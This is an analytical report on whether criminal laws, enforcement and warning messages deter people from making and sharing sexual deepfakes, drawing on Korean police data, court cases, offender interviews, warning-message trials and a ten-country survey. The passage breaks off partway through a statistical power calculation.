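By late September 2024, South Korean police had received 812 reports of deepfake sex crimes that year, 367 of them after the crackdown began on 28 August, according to The Korea Times' *387 apprehended for deepfake sex crimes this year, 80% teenagers* (2024). That is about 2 reports a day before the crackdown and 13 a day in its first month. The total had reached 964 by 25 October, according to The Korea Times' *Police apprehend 506 suspects over deepfake sex crimes this year* (2024), so police received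 about 5 reports a day over that next month.

Most of the spike in reports in late August must have come from publicity, which led people to search for images of themselves and made them more willing to report old ones. Offending is very unlikely to have increased sevenfold and then fallen by more than half within weeks. But reports stayed above their earlier level, averaging 5 a day over the following year, ten times the 2023 rate. That could reflect a lasting change in victims' willingness to report, a large increase in offending, or both. Reports had already risen to almost four times the 2023 rate in the first eight months of 2024, before the crackdown and the new offences.

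The effect of police work after a report is easier to estimate. Between the year to October 2024 and the year to October 2025, reports of all digital sex crimes rose from 3,270 to 4,413, and solved cases rose from 2,273 to 3,411. If police had kept solving 69.5% of reported cases, as in the earlier year, they would have solved about 3,070. So roughly 800 of the 1,138 additional solved cases came from the increase in reports, and about 340 came from police solving a larger share of them, which means offenders were more likely to be caught once a crime was reported.

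The number of deepfake sex videos that the Korean content regulator received for review fell by almost a third, from 23,109 in 2024 to 15,808 in 2025, while arrests rose sharply. This fall is weak evidence that enforcement worked, because the regulator received 17,378 videos in just the first eight months of 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026). The count also depends on how hard officials and victims look for videos, and the 2024 peak coincided with intensive monitoring of foreign sites.

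Arrest figures are therefore poor evidence of whether the law deters people. A crackdown that will eventually deter people should produce more arrests at first. Critics who cite the arrests as proof that the law has failed are reading too much into them, as are ministers who cite them as proof that it works.

### From a report to a sentence

In 2023, before the crackdown, Korean police suspended 38.2% of investigations under the article on fabricated sexual images, compared with 10.9% for digital sex crimes overall. Police can suspend a case when, for example, they cannot find the suspect or are waiting for evidence from abroad, so the high rate is consistent with the problems of anonymity and foreign platforms.

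Cases also dropped out in court, though fewer than at earlier stages. Between June 2020, when the offence began, and June 2024, Korean prosecutors took 87 people to court under that article. Of these, 24 went to prison, 34 received suspended prison sentences, 14 paid fines, two got deferred sentences and two were acquitted. 백 and 박 do not break down the other 11. In the studies of Korean judgments that they summarise, about half of defendants got suspended sentences, but the share sent to prison varied. Han Min-kyung found that 22% of 129 defendants went to prison, while Cho Hye-min found 42.8% in a later set of 152 judgments.

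Han also found that convictions often depended on whether the prosecutor could prove that the defendant meant to distribute the image, a requirement that judges interpreted strictly. The 2024 amendments removed this requirement, which should make convictions easier to get. The 87 cases all came before the change, so they cannot show whether this happened.

These figures supply much of the expected-sanction formula for South Korea before the crackdown. The rates for the first two steps have to be assumed, because nobody counts images that only their makers know about. The table reuses the invented rates from the earlier example, 20% for discovery and 25% for reporting.

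| Stage | Number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents of making or sharing | 9,920 | **Assumed**, by working back from the reports |
| Discovered by someone other than the maker | 1,984 | **Assumed** (20% of incidents) |
| Reported to police | 496 | Actual, 2021 to 2023 |
| Suspects apprehended | 283 | Actual, 2021 to 2023 |
| Defendants in criminal courts | 87 | Actual, but June 2020 to June 2024 |
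| Prison, suspended prison or fine | 72 | Actual, same longer period |
| Immediate prison | 24 | Actual, same longer period |

On these numbers, about 2.9% of incidents led police to a suspect, 0.7% led to a criminal sentence of some kind and 0.24% to prison. The last two percentages are somewhat too high because the court figures cover about a year more than the police figures. The police figures may also include suspects whom prosecutors charged under other laws.

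The assumed rates are probably too high. In an education ministry survey of 2,145 middle and high school pupils in November 2024, 2.8% said that someone had used their image in an illegal deepfake. If the school years in the survey hold about 1.7 million pupils (another assumption), that would be nearly 48,000 victims, not counting those who don't know. From 2021 to late October 2024, the police received only 1,460 reports from people of all ages. Even if every report came from a pupil and covered one and a half victims on average, fewer than 5% of these victims would appear in a police report. Only about 60 pupils in the survey said they were victims, so a few careless responses would change the estimate a lot, but only a very large error would raise the reporting rate to 25%.

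A low chance per incident can still add up for someone who keeps offending. If each incident separately carries a chance p of leading police to the offender, the chance that they catch him at least once in n incidents is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 2.9%, somebody who offends once has a 2.9% chance of being caught, which rises to about 50% after 24 offences. After 400 he would be almost certain to be caught, yet the Seoul officer allegedly made more than 400 images before police arrested him. The risk must therefore vary widely around the average. It is much higher than 2.9% for an image that a man posts publicly or sends to its subject, and far lower for one that he keeps private.

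Korean police have since become more likely to identify offenders. They apprehended 57 people per 100 reports in 2021 to 2023, and 79 per 100 in the year to October 2025. If Nagin is right that offenders fear being caught more than the sentence that might follow, this is the most promising change in the Korean record. But it affects only reported cases, which make up one in twenty of the cases in the table.

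### When the offender is a child

The steepest drop in the official figures, from 283 suspects to 87 defendants, is probably due more to the suspects' ages than to lenient prosecutors. Of the 283 suspects, 194 were teenagers and 89 were adults, so the number of adults nearly matches the number of defendants. The match is partly a coincidence, because the figures cover different periods and some teenagers do stand trial. But Cho could identify only about 16% of the offenders in the Korean judgments as teenagers, compared with about 69% of the suspects.

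South Korea does not criminally punish children under 14. Of the 506 people apprehended in the first ten months of 2024, 78 were below that age. Prosecutors can charge older teenagers as criminals or send them to a juvenile court, which orders measures such as counselling, probation or time in a juvenile institution. The National Assembly's 2024 increase in the maximum sentence therefore changed little for most suspects, who were unlikely to get anything close to the old maximum.

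Not all young offenders are pranksters. Moon (2025), in *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes*, describes a 15-year-old who ran deepfake channels on Telegram. A system meant to educate a boy who faked one picture of a classmate may be too weak for offenders like this, but a system designed for them would be much too harsh for most other young offenders.

This problem is worse for American prosecutors. Mithani (2025) explains in *As Deepfake Bans Take Effect, Child Offenders Remain a Stumbling Block* that states handle most juvenile justice, and that most states' laws on intimate images do not adjust the penalty for the offender's age. When the victim is a classmate, the offence may also count as making child abuse material. Louisiana's law on such material sets a minimum sentence of five years regardless of the offender's age. An advocate told Mithani that local prosecutors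 will mostly bring no charge when the only alternative is a charge meant for adults. A police officer told Stanford researchers that his county attorney was similarly reluctant to charge minors who shared nudes.

If heavy penalties often make prosecutors unwilling to charge young offenders, raising the penalty could make punishment less likely. Some states have tried to avoid this with milder options. South Carolina sends minors with no related record to family court and recommends counselling. Florida treats a first offence of using intimate images to harass someone as a misdemeanour and a second as a felony, while Massachusetts directs adolescents to a course on the law and the effects of sexting. Prosecutors are more likely to use these lighter penalties. There is little information on what happens to young American offenders in practice, so it is hard to say how often these options replace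 a felony charge and how often they replace doing nothing.

### The first sentences in the United States and Australia

Strahler, a man from Columbus, Ohio, received 15 years in prison on 8 September 2026, the first sentence under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. He had pleaded guilty in April to cyberstalking, producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, and publishing digital forgeries. The forgery offence carries at most two or three years, so very little of the sentence can be for synthetic images of adults.

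His conduct was also far from typical. From December 2024 to June 2025, he harassed at least six women with real and fake nude images, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio (*Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*). He threatened some of them with rape and mentioned their home addresses. He demanded nude photos from the women's mothers, threatening to circulate explicit fakes of their daughters if they refused. He also put the faces of local boys into videos of sex acts.

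Police quickly learned of the first man sentenced under the Take It Down Act, because a woman and her mother reported him after receiving 31 calls and texts from him in nine days. Cole (2026) recounts in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that local police charged him with misdemeanours in January 2025, but he continued offending after his release. They brought further misdemeanour charges in April. After more women complained in June, the case went to the FBI, which arrested him. Congress had passed the act only weeks before, and Ohio had no law specifically on deepfakes. He stopped only once he was in custody, so his case is better evidence for incapacitation than for deterrence.

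Australia's first federal sentence was much lighter. William Yeates, a law student in Adelaide, was 18 when he turned a teenager's graduation photo into pornography and spread the material through several X accounts. He pleaded guilty to two counts of creating or altering sexual material without consent and two of using an online service to harass or offend, according to Mamamia's *'I was not yours to expose.'* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Australian Man Who Made Deepfake Porn of Teenage Girl Avoids Jail* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a judge sentenced him to two years and three months, against a maximum of seven years, but released him immediately on a three-year order. He will go to prison only if he breaks the order's conditions. The sentence came almost 26 months after the offence took effect in law.

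Antonio Rotondo's case took even longer. Rotondo, a 56-year-old from Brisbane, was living in the Philippines when he made fake nudes of women and girls, including pupils at a private school, and put some on websites he ran. Queensland police arrested him in October 2023 after he travelled to the Gold Coast. In September 2026 he received two years in prison for 17 offences, 11 of them stalking. He had already served that time while awaiting trial, but he remains in custody on other charges, according to Information Age's *Deepfake creator jailed over sexualised images* (2026).

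Australia's online safety regulator had meanwhile brought a civil case against Rotondo. He admitted disobeying a judge's order to stop publishing the images and was fined A$25,000. In late 2025 the Federal Court added penalties of A$343,500. He told police that making the images was "fun" and that nobody could stop deepfakes. His case is one of the few documented failures of deterrence itself, because he clearly knew about the court order and ignored it. He was also living abroad and may have thought the order could not reach him.

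Prosecutors often choose a strong case to test a new law, so these first cases can show that a conviction is possible, but not how likely one is. The English offence of creating an image is also too new to judge by its convictions, because prosecutors have up to three years to bring charges.

### Seizing the sites that publish the images

Police can also target the websites where people post. In June 2026 the US Justice Department seized the web addresses of two sites that published sexual fakes of famous women, using the TAKE IT DOWN Act's power to confiscate property involved in the crime. Prosecutors called it the first seizure of its kind under the act. The addresses now display a law enforcement notice.

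The case shows how countries can cooperate against these websites. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports that Italian police alerted US authorities and shared evidence with France under the Budapest Convention. On 10 June, French police arrested a 47-year-old man in Nice. They accuse him of helping to run one of the sites, where investigators counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people.

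A single operation against a site like this can remove far more material than prosecuting one user. It may also lead police to users. Investigators found 200,000 accounts, and if the site's records include genuine email or internet addresses, police could identify people whom no victim could have named. So far the only reported arrest is of the alleged administrator.

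## Whether would-be offenders know the law and respond to risk

Someone who makes a fake nude in South Korea runs a small risk of punishment, though the risk has probably grown since 2024. That risk will deter them only if they know about it, think it applies to them and care enough to stop. Interviews and surveys give some idea of what offenders were thinking. Experiments with online warnings are better evidence of how a threat affects behaviour, but none of the trials described below tested a warning about synthetic images of adults.

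### What offenders wanted

Flynn, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, interviewed ten Australian adults who had made and shared synthetic intimate images, along with 15 victims. A recruitment company found them through its database of people willing to take part in research. Eight of the ten offenders were men, and their ages ranged from 22 to 53. All ten had shared images, so the interviews don't cover people who make images and keep them private.

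The offenders gave three main motives: curiosity about the technology, approval from friends, and revenge. Some, mostly those over 35, were amazed that such a thing was possible and wanted to try it. One man made fake sexual images of male friends for their stag parties and had images printed on T-shirts. Another enjoyed his friends' admiration for his technical skill. Revenge came up only in connection with former partners or romantic rejection. Victims also reported money as a motive. Four described strangers who threatened to send fakes to the victims' friends unless they paid.

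A larger survey found a similar mix. Google researcher Rebecca Umbach and colleagues surveyed 7,231 adults in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, as described in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026). People who had made images most often said they were experimenting with the technology or showing off, while those who had shared them most often said they did it for fun or as a joke. But 22% of makers and 26% of sharers said they wanted to destroy the target's reputation, and 12% of makers and 20% of sharers said they did it for money. These percentages are rough because only about 3% of respondents, perhaps 230 people, admitted to any of this conduct. People who blackmail strangers may also be less willing than pranksters to admit it in a survey.

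The motives matter for deterrence because they determine what an offender would give up by stopping. A man who is only curious can satisfy his curiosity in other ways, so a small risk might deter him. Someone who wants his friends' approval gains nothing if they react with disgust or if one of them might report him. A man who wants to hurt his former partner has a stronger motive and may be too angry to weigh the consequences. One interviewee, who circulated fakes of an employee after their relationship ended, told Flynn and colleagues that he had felt "out of control" and had known he might harm her.

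### Whether they thought it was wrong, or illegal

Most people take the making of these images seriously. Indicator's *Synthetic non consensual intimate imagery*, a library of research summaries, describes a survey of 315 Americans by Brigham and colleagues. Large majorities called making and spreading the images "totally unacceptable", though respondents were noticeably more tolerant of people who look for them. In a British survey by the charity Internet Matters, 55% of teenagers thought a deepfake nude would be worse for the victim than a real one.

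The offenders Flynn and colleagues interviewed often agreed that synthetic intimate images could do harm, but made an exception for their own. One distinguished malicious fakes that look real from fakes "clearly done as a joke". Another belonged to an online group in which up to 20 people edited and circulated a woman's pictures from OnlyFans, a subscription site. A couple of members raised concerns, but the group decided she was "fair game" because she had put the originals online herself. Criminologists call such excuses techniques of neutralisation. Someone who uses them could know that deepfake abuse is a crime and still not realise that the law covers what he did.

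There is little direct evidence about whether would-be offenders know the law. Flynn and colleagues asked offenders whether they had known that police could charge them, but their article reports only on conduct and motives. They interviewed them in June 2024, while Parliament was still debating the federal offence, so even a well-informed participant could have been unsure of his legal position.

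Surveys of teenagers mostly cover victimisation and exposure. According to Indicator, the American child-safety organisation Thorn found that 6% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said someone had targeted them with a deepfake nude. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, found that 15% of American pupils knew of a deepfake of someone connected with their school. Neither figure measures what teenage offenders believed about the law. Mithani is surely right that most teenagers do not keep up with criminal codes, but they can learn that something is illegal without reading the statute.

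About 60% of teachers and pupils in the think tank's survey also said their school had not told them how it would deal with deepfake nudes. This finding may matter more. If Nagin is right that offenders mainly fear others finding out, a school's response is a large part of the risk for a 15-year-old, and many pupils don't know what that response would be.

### Whether they expected to be caught

None of the ten Australian offenders had faced legal sanctions. Only one mentioned being threatened with the police, by a former partner who did not follow through. Flynn and colleagues argue that the lack of consequences also led offenders to see their conduct as less harmful. If so, weak enforcement undermines both the law's deterrent threat and its message that the conduct is wrong.

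At least one of the ten did think about being caught. He set up fake dating profiles of a former partner and filled them with sexualised fakes, but avoided source photographs "that could be traced to me". The risk of being caught changed how he committed the abuse but did not stop him. If other offenders do the same, a greater perceived risk could reduce the number of images but make the rest harder to trace.

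Mithani reports that in a 2017 survey by the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, an American organisation that campaigns against online abuse, people who had committed image-based sexual abuse said the threat of jail was among the strongest deterrents. The organisation has used this result to argue for criminal laws.

The result is hard to reconcile with research on other crimes, where longer sentences seem to add little deterrence. Respondents may have been reacting to the prospect of being caught and exposed as well as imprisoned, since "the threat of jail" combines all three. People are also poor judges of what would have stopped them, and the survey predates nudification apps that anyone can use in seconds.

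### Experiments with warning messages

Jeremy Prichard, a law scholar at the University of Tasmania, and his colleagues avoided this problem by watching what people did. They built a working fitness website for men and placed advertisements on it for a pornography site that did not exist beyond its entrance page. Visitors who clicked did not know they were in an experiment. The researchers randomly chose which of them would see a full-screen warning before reaching the entrance page, then counted how many people clicked "enter".

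The first trial, reported in *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users* (2022), advertised "barely legal" pornography because it was a lawful stand-in for child abuse material. The genre features adult women who look younger. Of the 419 participants, 100 saw no warning, and 73% of these tried to enter the site. The most effective warning was that viewing the material might be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest. Of those who saw it, 48% tried to enter, according to CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of evaluated crime-prevention programmes. A warning that police could track users by their internet addresses was almost as effective.

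Two other warnings in the trial were about harm. One said that the material might lead viewers to become aroused by children, and the other said that the women shown might suffer lasting distress. Of the people shown the less effective of these warnings, 62% still tried to enter. This suggests that legal risk is the stronger argument, but the harm groups had only 74 and 65 members, so the difference between 62% and 73% could easily be chance. The difference between 62% and 48% is only slightly more reliable.

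The next trial is closer to the sharing of synthetic intimate images. Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022), in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, advertised free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. The 528 participants were probably mostly Australian men aged 18 to 32. Some saw a warning that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime. The warning carried the logo of Australia's online safety regulator. Of those who saw no warning, 60% tried to enter the site, compared with 43% of those who saw the warning alone and 38% of those who saw it with a short animation of a man being arrested. The animation's extra effect was small enough to be due to chance.

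The warning mostly deterred less committed men. About half of the men who saw it went on to the entrance page, and 79% of those clicked "enter", compared with 64% of the unwarned men who reached the same page. Becker's model predicts this pattern when perceived risk rises modestly.

Prichard and colleagues conclude that the warning raised the perceived risk, and that is probably at least part of the explanation. But the warned men also had to click through an extra page, which gave them another chance to change their minds. No group in the trial saw a neutral message, so we cannot tell how much of the effect came from the legal threat and how much from the interruption. The law in the warning also would not have covered a picture of an adult girlfriend. Prichard and colleagues expect a warning about the right offence to work even better, which is plausible. But many participants may have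 wanted only free pornography, which is easier to give up than revenge. The researchers also could not see whether the men who turned back went to a real site instead.

Warnings can also work by offering help instead of threatening legal consequences. In *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (2024), Prichard, Wortley and colleagues repeated the "barely legal" experiment with 474 men and included warnings that encouraged them to seek confidential help. About three quarters of the men who saw no warning tried to enter, compared with about 35% of those who saw the deterrent warning and about 40% and 47% of those who saw the two therapeutic ones. The deterrent warning again did best, but the therapeutic warnings achieved most of the same effect.

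### Warnings on real search engines

For more than a decade, Google has shown a notice to people who search for child sexual abuse material. The earlier notice covered illegality and how to report material. In February 2025, Google replaced it with one that also covered the consequences for the searcher and gave most prominence to sources of help. In *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*, Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026) compared about 700,000 search sessions in nine countries that got the new notice with about 370,000 in five countries that had no notice. They estimated that the new notice reduced the share of sessions with another such search by 3.8 percentage points. Only 0.73% of sessions included a click on a link to help.

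The reduction looks small next to Prichard's results, but it measures the advantage of a new notice over an old one, and having a notice rather than none could have a larger effect. Because the new notice combined messages about illegality, consequences and help, the study cannot show which of them made the difference.

Umbach and colleagues also describe an evaluation on Pornhub, where 82% of users who received a warning did not search for such material again in the same session. Some of those users would have stopped without a warning, so the figure overstates the warning's effect.

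Warnings about police are less believable where users are anonymous. In *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*, Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026) tested eight messages and a neutral one on a search engine for Tor, a network that hides its users' internet addresses. More than three million searches triggered a warning over 140 days. Messages about the harm to children produced the most clicks on a self-help programme, more than those about arrest and job loss. The click rate rose from 8.73% before the campaign to 15.67% during it, though this may be partly due to moving the programme's link to the top of the page. Clicking on a link to help also does not mean giving up the search, so the trial does not show that moral appeals deter people better than legal ones.

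Teenagers may also be harder to convince. Prichard and colleagues cite an American study in which adolescents rated a warning that "police may be called" as less effective than adults did, possibly because they did not believe it. A plain statement that something is a crime is easier to believe than a claim that the police are watching. Prichard and colleagues think such a statement would work on 15- to 17-year-olds, but they could not recruit minors to test this.

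Search engines could show similar warnings to people looking for synthetic intimate images or the tools that make them. *Think Twice Before You Search* (Rao and Thakur, 2025) examines warnings on searches for non-consensual intimate images, both real and AI-generated. It points out that searching can lead people to share or create images, or to see the practice as normal. However, the results for child abuse material may not carry over. Nearly everybody knows that such material is illegal and despises it, so a warning mainly reminds people of what they already know. A warning about fake nudes of adults would tell some people something new, which could make it more effective, but these images carry less stigma, which could make it less effective.

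### Lessons from attack-for-hire services

Police have already used search advertising against another online crime that attracts curious young people. Attack-for-hire services, often called booters, flood a website or a rival gamer's connection with traffic until it stops working. They charge little, require no skill and are easy to find with a search engine. In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Ben Collier, Alice Hutchings and colleagues used decoy computers to record attacks over five years, then checked whether the number changed after police and courts acted.

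News of court cases had no consistent effect on the number of attacks. Taking down a single service reduced attacks only briefly. In December 2018, an FBI-led operation closed several services at once and included arrests, which cut attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks.

The most relevant evidence comes from an advertising campaign by Britain's National Crime Agency. From December 2017 to June 2018, the agency bought Google advertisements that told young people in Britain who searched for these services that the attacks were illegal. During the campaign, attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks on American ones continued to rise. This was not a randomised trial, and the researchers could locate the targets but not the customers. Still, it suggests that a cheap message shown to people who are about to offend can deter them more than a widely reported sentence that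 they may never hear about.

Nudification apps resemble booters in ways that should make advertising useful. One of the Australian offenders told Flynn and colleagues that he had "literally Googled it" and used the first suitable website he found. Many customers in both markets are curious, think they are doing little harm and may not know the law. An advertisement could reach them before they make their first image, when they have no habit or paid subscription to give up.

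The comparison is weaker in other respects. A booter customer who loses interest can find another way to win a game, but sexual desire or anger at a former partner may not fade as easily. Someone who learns about an app from a friend or in a chat room never sees a search advertisement, and someone with an open-weight model on his own computer need not search again. Decoy computers can count booter attacks wherever the customers are, but there is no similar way to count the fake nudes that people make at home, so the police could run the same campaign and never find out whether it had worked.

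### Which offenders look deterrable

The case for deterrence is strongest for curious first-time users, who have little to lose by stopping. The experiments suggest that a credible, well-timed warning turns back a substantial minority of people like them. The evidence that warnings change behaviour is fairly strong, because it includes three randomised trials, but the evidence that they would work on makers of synthetic images is only moderate, because it comes from people seeking other material. It also supports showing people warnings rather than only passing a law, since a man put off by a full-screen warning might never have heard of the offence if Parliament had relied on newspapers to report it.

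People who know their victim face a higher risk than most offenders, because the victim may guess who they are and they have friends, jobs or school places to lose. Those who do it as a joke therefore seem deterrable, and a friend's disapproval might be enough to stop them. But this is inferred from their motives, because nobody in these trials was planning to fake a picture of a friend.

Deterrence looks less promising for vengeful former partners, even though they are easy to identify. They may want the victim to know who did it, and in Ohio James Strahler kept harassing women after local police had charged him. But the man who hid his tracks on dating apps was plainly capable of planning, and another Australian told Flynn and colleagues that he was tempted to put fakes of his former partner on pornography websites but did not. He gave no reason, so fear, conscience or lack of effort may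 have stopped him. With so few cases, the evidence is weak either way.

Anonymous hobbyists look much harder to deter. They often target people they have never met, and some produce images in great numbers. The technology news site DIGIT reports that one creator posted over 1,800 videos, and Indicator describes two users of a large deepfake site who posted more than 300 videos of 38 Guatemalan newscasters. Somebody this committed resembles the men who clicked past Prichard's warnings. He also has good reason to think that the police will not find him, and according to the Tor study, threats of tracing are unlikely to have much effect on such users. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) also supports the view that they are hard to deter. But hobbyists who ignore a threat they do not believe might react differently if police began arresting people from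 a seized site's user records, so the evidence that they are not deterred now is stronger than the evidence that they cannot be deterred.

*The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* (Puglielli and Craanen, 2025) describes users who promote and sell access to the tools on adult forums, 4chan and X. People who do this for money should be sensitive to the risk of punishment, perhaps more so than an angry former partner. But a British or Australian offence adds almost nothing to that risk if the seller lives where neither country's police can reach him. This is mostly reasoning from incentives, since the interviews and warning trials did not study sellers. In the booter market, closing many services at once had a larger effect than punishing individuals, but that is deterrence only to the extent that owners who could have reopened chose not to because of the risk.

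## What surveys of perpetration show in countries with specific laws

Interviews and warning trials help explain why some people stop and others carry on, but researchers need large surveys to find out how common the conduct is in a whole country and whether it is rarer where the law forbids it. Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes Towards and Knowledge of Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery in 10 Countries*, surveyed 16,693 adults in May and June 2023. Of these, 1.8% said they had made, shared or threatened to share a sexual deepfake video, and 2.2% said someone had done this to them. The figures are useful, but they don't establish the abstract's conclusion that specific laws are "inadequate to deter perpetration", which rests on some of the offenders living in countries with such laws.

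### How the survey counted offenders

The polling firm YouGov recruited at least 1,600 adults in each country from its panels, using quotas for age, gender and region, and removed bots and people who rushed through the questions. The researchers measured offending in two ways.

Respondents read a short description of "deepfake pornography" and said how familiar they were with the idea. Only the 28.1% who knew at least a little about it were asked whether they had watched it, made it or paid for it. Of all respondents, 6.2% said they had watched deepfake pornography of celebrities and 2.9% said they had watched it of ordinary people. Another question found that 0.6% had made it of an ordinary person, and 0.5% had paid someone else to.

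The 1.8% figure comes from separate questions about all forms of image-based sexual abuse since the respondent turned 18. Respondents counted as offenders only if they said they had done something with digitally altered images, then that the material included a video, and then that the video was a deepfake. By this measure, 1.0% had created a deepfake, 1.0% had threatened to share one and 0.7% had shared one. Some had done more than one of these.

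The 1.8% therefore leaves out people who made only still images, such as those produced by nudification apps. The survey also covered only adults and what they had done as adults, while in South Korea teenagers make up most of the suspects. So 1.8% is probably too low as an estimate of how many people have made synthetic intimate images of any kind.

Mistaken answers, by contrast, can inflate the reported rate, especially when few people have done the thing being measured. If 1% of innocent respondents ticked the wrong boxes, more than half of a 1.8% rate would be false. Men were about twice as likely as women to say that someone had created a deepfake of them (1.6% against 0.7%), which looks odd because nearly all the videos that researchers find online show women. Umbach and colleagues suggest that blackmailers target men with fakes that never reach the open web, and that the famous women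 in the online videos rarely answer surveys. That may be right, but men also reported more offending, and a small group of men who answered carelessly or as a joke would raise both figures.

### Rates in the ten countries

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which show how far a figure could plausibly be off because of chance in who took part. The column on laws follows the researchers' account of the legal position in 2023.

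| Country | Specific law in mid-2023 | Perpetration | Victimisation | Knew at least a little about deepfake pornography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Four states | 2.6% (1.8–3.5) | 2.3% (1.6–3.1) | 31% |
| Australia | Some states and territories | 2.4% (1.6–3.3) | 3.7% (2.8–4.7) | 33% |
| South Korea | National | 1.2% (0.7–1.8) | 3.1% (2.3–4.0) | 30% |
| Mexico | None | 1.2% (0.8–1.8) | 2.9% (2.2–3.8) | 26% |
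| France | None | 1.1% (0.7–1.8) | 1.6% (1.1–2.3) | 23% |
| Spain | None | 0.8% (0.4–1.3) | 1.4% (0.9–2.1) | 23% |
| Denmark | None | 0.7% (0.4–1.2) | 1.0% (0.6–1.6) | 21% |
| Poland | None | 0.5% (0.3–1.0) | 0.9% (0.5–1.4) | 19% |
| Netherlands | None | 0.4% (0.1–0.7) | 1.0% (0.6–1.6) | 39% |
| Belgium | None | 0.3% (0.1–0.7) | 0.7% (0.4–1.2) | 32% |

These percentages represent only about 46 respondents in the United States, 40 in Australia and five in Belgium. The overall 1.8% also depends heavily on the US rate, because the researchers weighted each country by its population and almost half the people in the ten countries are American. The unweighted average of the ten rates is 1.1%.

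### What the researchers concluded

The conclusion in the abstract of the paper's first version, from January 2024, was milder: "legislative action alone is not a sufficient solution to deter perpetration". Hardly anyone would disagree, since no criminal law stops everyone. "Inadequate to deter" can mean the same thing, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the laws deter nobody, or too few people to matter. The survey provides no evidence for either claim.

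Umbach and colleagues are more careful in the paper's discussion than in its abstract. They write that a law can deter only if the public knows the consequences of breaking it and courts punish people who do, and that very few people had been prosecuted where specific laws existed. They also think it reasonable to infer that few respondents knew about the laws, since most had barely heard of deepfake pornography. This suggests that the laws were little known and little used, rather than that people believed they could be punished and ignored the risk.

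The South Korean figures support their point about enforcement. South Korea has about 44 million adults, so a rate of 1.2% would mean roughly 500,000 offenders. From 2021 to 2023, the police apprehended 283 people of all ages for deepfake sex crimes. Even if most of the people who reported offending in the survey had answered carelessly and had not offended, the chance of being caught was tiny.

Evidence on awareness is thinner, because the survey did not test whether people knew the law. Many people wrote in the comments that they did not know whether their country had penalties. Just over half of the South Koreans who commented wanted stronger laws, three years after their National Assembly had created an offence. Some may have thought the offence too weak, and others may never have heard of it. These counts are rough, because the two people who sorted the comments agreed only slightly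 more often than chance. Thorn's *1 in 8 teens know someone targeted by deepfake nudes* provides better evidence of ignorance, reporting that a fifth of American teenagers believed it was legal to make a deepfake nude of someone else.

People thought there should be a law even when they did not know of one. Respondents rated how far various acts deserved to be crimes, from −2 (definitely not) to 2 (definitely). The average was above zero for every act in every country, though it was lowest for viewing a deepfake, and men gave lower ratings than women. Public opinion therefore seems to favour these offences. On Robinson and Holcomb's account of norms, the law needs such support to influence what people think is acceptable.

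But the discussion also says that the high rates in South Korea and Australia show that laws are "not a panacea to eliminate or even reduce this behavior". The survey can support the claim that laws do not eliminate the behaviour, but not the claim that they fail to reduce it.

### Why continued offending does not show that the laws failed

The effect of a law is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). Suppose 2.6% of Americans offended. If 4% would have offended had no state passed a law, the laws stopped about a third of them, but if 2.6% would have offended anyway, the laws stopped nobody. The survey would show 2.6% in both cases.

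The wording of the questions makes this worse. Respondents reported anything they had done since turning 18, so a man of 40 who made a deepfake in 2018 and stopped when his state banned them would still count as an offender in 2023. Even if a new law stopped every offence from the day it took effect, a survey a year later would find almost the same rate as if the law had done nothing. The rate would fall only slowly, as young adults with no such history replaced older ones.

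Of the South Korean, Australian, British and American offences described at the start, only South Korea's original 2020 offence was in force when YouGov ran the survey. Victoria's took effect a month after the survey closed, and the rest came later. In the United States, the researchers list only California, Virginia, New York and Georgia as having specific laws. A little under a quarter of Americans live in those states, so most of the Americans who admitted the behaviour had probably broken no specific law on deepfakes.

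Even South Korea's law was narrower than the survey, which counted anyone who had created a deepfake, including Koreans who never meant to distribute it and so had broken no law at the time. Umbach and colleagues also mention that Koreans could get three years in prison just for viewing non-consensual intimate images, but that penalty did not cover synthetic images of adults until the 2024 reform.

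### The country ranking

This survey is poor evidence of the laws' effects. The average perpetration rate was 2.1% in the three countries with some specific law and 0.7% in the seven without. Reading that difference as an effect of the laws would imply that passing one triples the number of offenders, which is implausible.

A high rate of perpetration in a country with a specific law does not show that the law increased offending or that it had no effect, because countries differ in many ways that affect both offending and legislation. Legislators are more likely to act where the problem is already common or prominent in the news, so a high rate may be the cause of a law rather than its result. Most of the early tools and forums may have been easier to use for people who read English. People in some countries may also be more willing to admit shameful behaviour to a pollster. The comparison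 therefore mixes the effect of the law with the effects of everything else that differs, a problem statisticians call confounding.

Familiarity with deepfakes does not explain the figures well. Dutch respondents knew the most about deepfake pornography, but only 0.4% of them reported offending. Adjusting for one or two such differences between countries would probably not make the comparison reliable.

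Comparing US states with each other would be fairer, because people in different states have more in common than Americans and Belgians do. But only about 400 of the American respondents would have lived in the four states with laws. At the national rate, about 11 of them would have reported committing an offence, so different answers from two or three people could reverse the result.

### How large a survey would have to be

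Even if the questions and timing were perfect, the small number of offenders in each survey would be a problem. If a new law cut the share of people who offend by a quarter, from 1.8% to 1.35%, that would be a considerable success for a law that costs little to pass. But researchers who surveyed 1,600 people before the law and another 1,600 after it could expect to find about 29 offenders the first time and 22 the second. That difference of seven people could easily be due to chance.

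Power is the chance that a study will detect an effect that really exists. To calculate it here, start with the standard error of the difference, which measures how much the gap between two surveys varies by chance:

standard error = √[(0.018 × 0.982 + 0.0135 × 0.9865) / 1,600] ≈ 0.0044

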